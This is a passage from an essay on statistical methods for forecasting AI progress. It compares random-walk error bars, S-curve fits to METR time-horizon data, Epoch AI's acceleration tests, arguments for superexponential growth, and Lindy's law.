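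The competitions justify suspicion of trends in noisy business and economic series when forecasting a few years ahead. They don't justify cutting every trend. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, likewise accept the golden rule's main ideas but object to applying it automatically. For a steady AI series, a damped trend with a parameter estimated from the data would probably end up close to constant growth. That parameter measures how erratic the trend has been so far, so it protects against noise but not against a ceiling that the series has not yet reached. A forecaster who damps a steady AI trend is adding a judgement about causes and should say so.

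The choice matters most over long periods. In the table, the constant-growth forecast is about two and a half times the damped one at three years and nearly 800 times at ten. Whether the three-year gap matters depends on how wide the error bars are.

### Why a regression line looks too certain

To get a doubling time, METR fits a regression line through its chart. If *y* is the logarithm of the quantity and *μ* its yearly growth, the model behind the line is

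*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt* + *e*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is a random error for that year alone. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here, each year's value is the previous year's value plus the usual growth and a new random shock *n*ₜ. The shocks accumulate because nothing pulls the series back to the trend line.

For example, suppose compute usually grows fivefold a year but last year grew tenfold. If the regression model is right and the old line is unchanged, last year's extra doubling was temporary, and compute will grow only 2.5-fold this year, returning to the line. In the random walk, the extra doubling is permanent, and the best forecast is another fivefold increase. The random walk seems more natural for technology, since engineers keep using a better process once they discover it. Farmer and Lafond also found that it gave more accurate forecasts on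 average, especially at short range.

Its error bars follow from two sources of error. Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *m* the number of past yearly changes and *τ* the number of years ahead. New shocks arrive every year, and because they are independent their variances add up to *K*²*τ*. The forecaster has also had to estimate the growth rate by averaging *m* noisy changes, so the estimate is typically off by *K*/√*m*. That mistake repeats in every year of the forecast and after *τ* years has grown to *τK*/√*m*, which has a variance of *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together, the variance of the forecast error is *K*²*A*, where

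*A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The standard error of the forecast is *K*√*A*. With ten years of data and a forecast three years ahead, *A* is 3 + 0.9. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true growth rate, so shocks account for most of the uncertainty. Ten years ahead, *A* is 10 + 10, and the two contribute equally. In the regression model, shocks don't accumulate, so they add only one year's noise however far ahead the forecast goes. This is why a line drawn through a chart tends to look more certain than it should.

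A forecaster usually has to estimate *K* from the same short record, which may happen to cover an unusually calm period. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use a Student t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but gives more weight to large errors. With a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the forecast. With a t distribution, it extends about 2.3 if the record has ten yearly changes and about 2.8 if it has five.

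They had to make one more adjustment because good years tend to follow good years in their data. Shocks in the same direction don't cancel out as often, so the errors grow larger. If the formula leaves out this correlation, it predicts squared errors about half as large as those they observed.

### The test on past technologies

To test whether such error bars are reliable, Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on the costs of technologies including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They began with 66 series and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each possible year, they estimated the growth rate and *K* using only the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the series. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

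The squared errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, and the distribution of errors was close to the t distribution. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest that could reasonably be tested. This is expected if growth rates are fairly stable, and it favours using the whole record over only its latest part. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted. This mildly supports damping at long range, though few series were long enough to test it.

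Several of the series contain clear breaks, where a trend changes. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the forecast errors include their effects, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. This claim is more about the error bars than the central forecasts. A break can make the central forecast badly wrong, but across many technologies such misses happened about as often as expected under the model.

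Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation between shocks to match the size of the errors, which helped the model pass this test. The value that matched was 0.63, but the series themselves averaged about 0.25, and the model failed with that lower value. Some of the extra width of the error bars may therefore be making up for breaks or something else that the model leaves out. Still, they adjusted only one number, and it gave a good match at 20 distances, which was not guaranteed.

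Dropping 13 technologies is a more serious weakness. The excluded series include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, but they decided which ones were improving by looking at each whole series, including the years they then forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year for eight years, then climbs back to its starting point over the next eight. The rule excludes this technology because it shows no significant improvement overall. A forecaster in the eighth year, extrapolating from the previous five, would have predicted three more years of decline, and the actual cost after those three years would have been nearly twice the forecast. The rule leaves out this error and others caused by complete reversals, which are the breaks that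 would produce the largest extrapolation errors.

The exclusions may not have made the error bars look better than they are. Many of the dropped series are probably close to a random walk without drift, and the method can handle those by forecasting little change with wide error bars. Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the selection by repeatedly removing half the technologies at random, and the pattern of errors held. But they removed them from the 53 that had already passed, so the check doesn't show how including the other 13 would have changed the errors. The hindcasts are good evidence about technologies that kept improving, but weaker evidence about whether a technology that has improved so far will continue to.

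### Does time drive progress, or production?

Extrapolating a trend over years treats progress as a function of time. Experience curves, also known as Wright's law, instead relate progress to production, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of hindcast to 51 products and technologies. Experience curves and time trends performed about equally well, even though the experience-curve forecasts used actual future production. This is because cumulative production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and you can't tell from cost data whether time or production was responsible. When production grows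 at a constant rate, the two methods even have the same formulas for forecast error.

The two rules give different forecasts when the growth of production changes pace. If production began doubling every four years instead of every two, a time trend would still predict a 20% fall in cost every two years, while an experience curve would predict one every four. For AI, cumulative training compute could stand in for production. If progress depends on compute, capability growth would slow when compute growth slows, even though the past trend over time shows no sign of slowing. Lafond and colleagues point out that a time trend works just as well for forecasting business as usual. Their method can be used to predict the effect of changing production only if production causes the improvement, and lower costs might instead cause people to produce more.

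### A forecast interval for training compute

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to the price of solar modules. The price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. From 33 yearly changes, they forecast that the decline would probably continue at the same pace, with about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

For training compute, suppose again that it has grown fivefold a year, this time for ten years. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the yearly growth rate on the scale that the formula uses is 1.61. Without a reliable *K* for compute, a forecaster might borrow one. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile, and Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation

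*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × growth rate.

For compute, this gives a *K* of about 1.24. Three years ahead, *A* is 3.9 and its square root is 1.97, so the standard error is 1.24 × 1.97, or about 2.46. This is in natural-log units, so it corresponds to a factor of about 12. The central forecast is 125-fold growth, and roughly two thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard error of it, between about 11-fold and about 1,460-fold. The 95% interval runs from no growth at all to about 15,000-fold.

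A forecaster with yearly data on compute would use compute's own volatility. If compute grew 3.5-fold in five of the ten years and 7.1-fold in the other five, for example, the average would still be fivefold, but *K* would be only 0.38, and one standard error would be a factor of about 2.1. The table also includes a curved relation that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same 53 technologies, which gives a *K* of 0.71.

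| Where *K* comes from | *K* | One standard error either way | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line relation | 1.24 | 11- to 1,460-fold | 1- to 15,000-fold |
| Curved relation | 0.71 | 31- to 510-fold | 8- to 2,000-fold |
| Illustrative compute record | 0.38 | 60- to 260-fold | 23- to 670-fold |

The central forecast and the amount of past data are the same in every row. How informative the forecast is depends almost entirely on *K*. With the illustrative record, a forecaster could rule out a standstill with some confidence, but with the straight-line relation, a standstill is at the very edge of the 95% interval. Damping the trend with a φ of 0.9 would lower the central forecast to 51-fold. That shift is smaller than one standard error in the first two rows and slightly larger than one in the third.

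These intervals leave out the tendency of good years to follow good years. Including it at the strength Farmer and Lafond found would raise the factor of 12 to about 22, and the factor of 2.1 to about 2.5. The widest interval would then include a fall in compute of about 70%. If the quantity being forecast is the largest training run so far, it cannot fall, so the lower end of such an interval needs correcting by hand.

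The borrowed *K* is doubtful because it comes from extending the relation far beyond the data. Of the 53 technologies, 48 improved at logarithmic rates of 0.12 a year or less. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84, about half the 1.61 assumed for compute. Both relations fit the known technologies reasonably well, but they give very different values of *K* at 1.61, where no data exist to check them. The straight line also overstates the volatility of some computer hardware. It predicts a *K* of 0.40 for transistors and 0.46 for hard disks, but the actual values were 0.24 and 0.32.

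METR's chart allows a rough check against real AI data, although it shows time horizons rather than compute. Across GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 6.3-fold a year between March 2023 and February 2026. Growth was uneven, and the differences between the four steps imply a *K* of about 1.3, compared with the 1.4 that the straight-line relation would have given. From a starting point of 12 hours, the central forecast for a year later would be about 75 hours, with a range of 16 to 350 hours at one standard error either side.

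Four steps between hand-picked models are very little evidence, and some of this volatility is error in METR's measurements, which averages out over a longer record. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from the points' closeness to a line that AI progress is much steadier than the borrowed *K* suggests. The uncertainty applies to sceptics' forecasts too, since the interval extends far above the trend as well as far below it.

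Compute also differs from the quantities in the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond forecast unit costs, whereas total training compute also depends on how much companies decide to spend, which makes it more like the amount produced. A board can halve a training budget in one meeting, but no comparable decision doubles the cost of producing chips. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to deviate systematically from exponential growth. They note that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based only on past production would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing.

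A forecaster can deal with this by splitting the series into two parts and forecasting each separately. Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing so when the parts have different causes. Road deaths, for example, depend on miles driven and on deaths per mile. In one study of accident, sales and production figures, this method reduced errors by 64% for the nine series that suited it.

For AI, the parts would be operations per dollar and dollars spent. If operations per dollar rose by 40% a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, they would grow about 2.7-fold in three years. At that speed, the straight-line relation gives a *K* of 0.28, well within the range of the tested technologies, and with ten years of data one standard error is a factor of only about 1.7. But spending would have to rise about 46-fold in the same three years to produce the rest of the 125-fold growth, and the hindcasts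 include no series on spending.

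## Testing whether growth is slowing or speeding up

The forecasts so far assume that growth varies around one average rate. If that rate has recently changed, they start from the wrong slope. People usually check by fitting a curve that can bend and seeing where it bends. A few years of data are rarely enough to tell whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

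The standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, follows the equation

*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*.

Here *y* is the quantity, *y*′ is the speed at which it grows, *k* is its initial growth rate and *L* is its ceiling. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate at any moment, *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracketed term is almost 1, and growth is almost exponential at the rate *k*. The ceiling affects the data only through the bracketed term, so to estimate it, a forecaster has to measure how far the growth rate has already fallen below *k*.

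Early on, a logistic curve's growth rate hardly falls. If a quantity starts out doubling every four months, its doubling time is 4.04 months at 1% of its ceiling, 4.4 months at 10%, and eight months at half. The curve's level is no easier to use, because it lies below the original exponential by only the fraction *y*/*L*. At 10% of the ceiling, that gap is 10%, much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's readings, which is about a factor of two. Going from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes more than a year at this speed, and the data from that year are enough to estimate *k* well but hardly narrow the range for *L*.

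*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a mild and a severe form of the problem. In the mild form, the process really is logistic. Three perfect readings would be enough to determine the whole curve, but a little noise makes the ceiling very uncertain. The paper cites an analysis of a growth model in which early readings depended strongly on the growth rate *k* and barely on the ceiling *L*, while readings after the inflection point depended on *L* and barely on *k*.

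In the severe form, nobody knows how growth will slow. The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up, but a real process need not do that. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a growth rate that stays exactly at *k* until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to fall. They plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The curves are identical below a level of 0.25, so nobody could tell them apart there, even with infinitely many perfect readings. Fitting a logistic curve to those readings would still give an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula.

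They also simulate an epidemic in a population with two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. In one version, most of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in the large group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious. The case counts are the same for about 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases contain little information about the large group, which determines the outcome. Similarly, AI trends come mostly from tasks that a computer can score, and may contain little information about progress on other kinds of work.

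### Where a fitted curve puts the bend

Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted S-curves tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Noise alone wouldn't cause this, because it would make forecasts wrong in both directions about equally often. In one simulated outbreak, the true inflection point came around day 20. When they fitted logistic curves to the cases known by each earlier day, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date did.

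A logistic curve fitted to exponential growth tends to put its inflection point near the present. An inflection point long before the present would contradict the data, and one far in the future would hardly change the fit. One near the present lets the curve follow any random dip in the last few points. Since a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level.

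Forecasts of "peak oil", the moment when world oil production starts to decline, have repeatedly been too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that the peak would come between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper forecast that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. Software that fits S-curves makes the same mistake as the people in Alexander's examples of badly timed slowdowns, who may have relied on intuition.

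Ceilings estimated before the inflection point are fairly consistently too low, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds. This would be wrong for a process that meets strong resistance early on and much less later.

Their main remedy is to use knowledge about the process that doesn't come from the data. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so its ceiling has a known upper limit. They also tested whether it helps to know the growth rate. From five noisy readings taken before the inflection point, they estimated a ceiling whose true value was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate too and 1.04 when they knew it. But the test makes the method look better than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so an estimate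 made without any data would have been exactly 1.

METR's time horizon has no known upper limit comparable to the size of a population, so any estimate of its ceiling has to come from the shape of the curve or from a theory of what limits AI.

### An S-curve on METR's chart

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models complete half the time. They used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

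They built a second model by multiplying two parts, the capability of the base model and the contribution of reasoning. When each part follows its own S-curve, the inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also tried this model with exponentials and with flexible curves called splines. The table gives the mean squared error of every curve they compared. The square root, in minutes, shows the size of a typical error.

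| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 min |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 203.69 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 min |
| Two splines multiplied | 511.80 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,874.67 | 54 min |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but this was almost certain to happen because it is the only curve in the table that Ge and colleagues chose by minimising that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the success rates on individual tasks. Because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, an S-curve fitted to the same data by the same measure will always do at least as well, even when the true process is exponential.

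The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. With almost no contribution from reasoning, the model with two exponentials turns into a single exponential. If Ge and colleagues had fitted it directly to the horizons, it would have done about as well as METR's exponential or better. Instead, its squared error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models most of the influence. Suppose a curve is 25% too high for both a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 160-minute horizon. It misses by one minute and by 40 minutes, so the squared errors are 1 and 1,600. On a logarithmic scale, both misses would count the same. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore miss GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 by a large multiple with little effect on its total error, as long as it passes close to the last few models. From o1-preview in September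 2024 onward, those models lie roughly on a straight line when plotted in minutes, so an S-curve can fit them well because its middle is nearly straight.

Logarithms suit this data better because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is proportional to their size. A twofold error is two minutes for one model and more than an hour for another. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve has no inflection point, since its percentage growth rate falls from the start. The date of 6 June 2025 is only when the fitted curve was adding the most minutes per month.

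Ge and colleagues admit several of these problems. They say the comparison of errors is unfair because the fitting methods differ, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They write that nobody has yet validated the assumption that base capability and reasoning multiply, and that other factors surely matter. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative and say they are not attempting a rigorous forecast.

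Later models contradict the single S-curve. Its fitted inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling, was in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the data that Ge and colleagues used, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's January 2026 figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was more than five hours. METR (2026) then put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

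That last figure is fragile. It drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, mainly because Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on four public research-engineering tasks where Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. METR also estimates that correcting for noise in the human times would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, and can't rule out a 60% reduction. But even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, so bringing it below the S-curve's ceiling would probably take more than one of these corrections.

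Growth was faster than both Ge and colleagues' curve and the exponential they were criticising. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of under three hours in November 2025 would still have been under four hours in February 2026.

Their two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Results from before July therefore can't distinguish the two forecasts. METR's evaluations from November 2026 suggest that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau. But METR used new tasks, so these results don't simply extend the old chart.

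The version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still puts the inflection point in the past. Later measurements don't support that date, but they support the paper's claim that existing exponential forecasts are fragile, because the seven-month trend also failed within months.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

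How well a curve fits old data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, as Ge and colleagues' S-curve shows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead judges curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Steady progress appears as a straight line on all four scales.

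| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one break | The pace may change once, at a date estimated from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises, with the pattern estimated from the data |
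| Exponential | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For METR's horizons, it started with models released up to January 2024, fitted each curve to them and measured the error in its predictions for later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cut-off.

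Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, were the most accurate overall on these three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI changed how it selected the models, such as by including only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several of the accelerating curves were nearly as accurate, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

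A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The benchmark allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers have not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break in the trend.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both suit reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced reasoning models. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The three measures also aren't fully independent evidence of a speedup, because a change in training that mainly helps with checkable problems would raise all of them.

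If reasoning models improve along their own straight line, growth changed from one constant rate to a faster one, and the natural forecast is that the time horizon will keep growing exponentially at the new rate. If progress instead follows a single curve that keeps getting steeper, the growth rate would continue to rise. Epoch AI's results favour two straight lines, but not by enough to rule out the curve.

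None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and five of them can only speed up. Epoch AI therefore tested whether progress had accelerated, and its results are little evidence about whether a plateau is coming. The people who proposed treating reasoning models separately also already knew how well those models had done. Testing on later data protects against overfitting the numbers in a formula, but it can't remove hindsight from the choice of formula. The period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only four or five separate half-years, so the results don't show which curve would be best five years ahead.

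The tasks themselves can also make growth appear to change pace, as with the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that much longer tasks could contain another easy stretch, or an unusually steep one that would make steady progress look like a slowdown. They also estimated the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates almost coincide with METR's published horizons, so the overall upward trend doesn't depend on the conversion, though the size of a particular jump can depend on it.

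### Curves that speed up forever

Growth is superexponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking. The most extreme of the common examples is the hyperbola, *y* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date when the curve reaches infinity. The quantity doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 16 years left, the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that four, and so on.

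In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published such a forecast for world population in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to population estimates covering about two thousand years and obtained

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, a Friday.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
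|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

In 1975, the forecast was, if anything, too low. But population growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and it kept falling as people had fewer children. The curve's good fit to two thousand years of data, and the fifteen years of data that followed, gave no reliable warning of this slowdown. Population cannot become infinite, whatever its exact limit, so the curve was certain to fail at some point before the date it gave, but it could not be used to predict when.

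Some forecasts of AI also use superexponential growth. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues that forecasters should give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements less than about 5% weight. He thinks such growth is fairly likely eventually, because AI will speed up AI research. But he objects to inferring it from the existing measurements by assuming that the trend will keep getting steeper.

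Hilton thinks the recent steepening has a temporary cause. Developers began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning from a small base of computing power, so they could expand it quickly. If this training starts at 1% of the cost of the rest, and that ratio grows tenfold each year, the costs are equal after two years. From then on, it can't keep outgrowing the total budget. *METR Time Horizons* similarly expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of spending on computation. A new technique might cause another jump, but he says the shape of the current one is no evidence of how often such techniques come along.

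He also has a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. On a task twice as long, a model has to do about twice as much work before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, so training it should take roughly twice as much computation. Exponential growth in computation would therefore produce exponential growth in horizons. He advises matching the data to the length of the forecast, using about the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five to forecast five years ahead, with wide error bars.

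When Hilton wrote, he considered AI's contribution to AI research too small to affect the chart, but that judgement may now be out of date. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without a matching rise in the growth of compute. This is compatible with AI contributing to the speedup but doesn't establish it, and one increase in the rate of progress would not show that the rate will keep rising.

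One of the forecasters behind AI Futures' model replied that he mostly agreed about the data, but that his group's reasons for expecting superexponential growth were conceptual. People who can manage very long projects seem to have general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that work for projects of any length. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks requires new skills like these, but he thinks going from a million years to ten million requires hardly any, even though both are tenfold increases.

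Hilton is not convinced that such skills exist. Combining ten projects of a million years each could be harder than doing them separately. He compares the argument to claiming that chess programs should gain 100 rating points more easily once they are already very strong, which has not happened. The forecaster answered that programs at that level are probably approaching the limits of chess, whereas an AI with a million-year horizon would only be about as capable as the best people.

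A related argument is that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially for AI to reach that stage by a definite date. Hilton replies that no real system is perfectly reliable. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would succeed at ten of them in a row only about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, its chance of success would fall to 50% at around 69 million years. The horizon is finite, as Hilton says, but that limit would make little difference to what such an AI could do.

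Whether growth is slowing or speeding up depends partly on how time horizons are defined. A METR researcher commented that METR could change how it fits success rates if some tasks turned out to be faulty or impossible to complete reliably. The AI Futures forecaster thought that horizons might become infinite on a perfect set of tasks but not on one with bugs. METR accepts there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but adds that AI Futures' forecasts depend heavily on exactly how fast the doubling time shrinks and that there is little data on this.

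The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how little the data constrains the shape of growth. It includes a curve that reaches infinity on an unknown date, starting with a range of plausible dates. Fitting the curve to METR's results barely changed that range. The exponential and quadratic curves, which were less than a year apart on month-long tasks, diverge further at longer horizons. The exponential reaches 125 years in July 2032 on average, and the quadratic in December 2029.

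Hilton has since asked whether mathematics might be an exception. He quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who described AI's progress by how long the problems it can solve take a good mathematician. By Brown's account, AI went from five-second problems to one-minute, ten-minute and then 100-minute problems, and each step took about a year, which is exponential growth of roughly tenfold a year. Brown had guessed that AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, in 2028, and says it happened much sooner. Hilton writes that a careful study confirming faster-than-exponential growth would be substantial evidence against his own view.

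A famous success is weak evidence by itself, because a time horizon describes what a model can do half the time and announcements leave out the problems it failed to solve. One commenter noted that Epoch AI's mathematics index showed no obvious superexponential growth, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. He also disputed Brown's dates. Requiring about 83% accuracy at every stage, he put the one-minute problems in September 2024, the ten-minute ones in December 2024 and the 100-minute ones in July 2025. On those dates, the first tenfold step took three months and the second took seven, which would indicate a slowdown rather than the acceleration Brown inferred.

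### Scoring curves on later results

A forecaster can try a small version of Epoch AI's test by hand. METR's horizons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were 3.5, 5 and 214 minutes. Suppose someone in August 2025 had used only these three horizons to forecast the best horizon six months later. The actual figure turned out to be about 12 hours.

| Curve | Forecast for February 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
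| S-curve with its inflection point at GPT-5 | at most 7.1 hours | at least 1.7 times too low |
| Exponential from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 8.4 hours | 1.4 times too low |
| Exponential from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 16 hours | 1.4 times too high |
| Quadratic in the logarithm, through all three | 44 hours | 3.7 times too high |

The two exponentials come closest, and the one based on recent data does about as well as the one based on a longer period. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so this single result can't rule out any of the four. The test becomes useful only when forecasters repeat it over many cut-off dates and measures.

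A usable rule is to judge curves only by how well they predict data not used to fit them. The forecaster should choose the curves and the scoring method before looking at the results, measure errors on a logarithmic scale when the uncertainty is proportional, and test predictions as far ahead as the intended forecast. If several curves do about equally well, the forecast should include all of them. Under this rule, the shape of a curve alone is not enough to date a turning point. A claim that growth will bend in 2027 needs separate evidence of a limit and of how close it is, and a claim that growth will keep speeding up needs evidence of what would cause that.

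Even a real change takes time to show. If the doubling time suddenly lengthened from four months to eight, then after eight months the quantity would be half what the old trend predicts. A single METR reading can be off by that much, so detecting the change sooner would take a series of readings.

METR's older tasks can no longer provide such a series. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it passes 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement, in less than two months. After that, scores on the same tasks would flatten even if models kept improving at the old rate, because there would be few tasks left that they couldn't do.

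## Estimating how long an unexplained trend will last

A forecaster who cannot explain a trend or tell from its shape when it will bend can still use its age to estimate how long it will last. Lindy's law, Alexander's rule for black-box trends, gives a trend an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's Deli. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the fullest account of when the law works.

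### Gott's argument from a random visit

The best-known derivation comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott reasoned that because nothing about the Wall's history had determined the date of his trip, he had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life was over, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters were over, it had two years and eight months. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of ending between those limits, and it came down 20 years later. He published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place, or in this case a special time.

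The general rule takes only a few steps. Suppose a trend has lasted *T* years and will last another *F*, which nobody knows. The fraction of its life already over is *T*/(*T* + *F*). If we are observing it at a random moment of its life, that fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *t* more years exactly when the fraction is no greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability *x* of being no greater than *x*, so

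P(at least *t* more years) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

The probability is one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median remaining life is *T*. There is a 25% chance that the trend ends within another *T*/3 and a 25% chance that it lasts more than another 3*T*. Gott usually gives a 95% interval, from *T*/39 to 39*T*. For a trend that is seven years old, that is about two months to 273 years.

The trend's mean remaining duration is infinite. It equals the sum of the chances that the trend is still running at each future moment, and those chances shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit. This doesn't mean we should expect the trend to last forever. A small chance of an enormously long duration dominates the mean, so the median is more useful.

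Mandelbrot's version of the law was about the mean remaining life, and Ord shows that it is incompatible with the version about the median. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², and the median remaining life is only about 0.41*T*. People often quote one version of the law but calculate with the other.

### Alexander's two uses of the rule

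In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, written in May 2026, Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, making it seven years old. He estimates that, to someone who regards the whole field as a mystery, the chance of the trend ending within two years is 22%, or 2/(7 + 2). He says the law describes how long a process continues "on average", but the 22% comes from the median version, and Mandelbrot's version would have given 40%.

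He supports the rule with an example of two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers would expect the second to erupt much sooner. By Gott's formula, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 86% for the second and about one in 900 million for the first.

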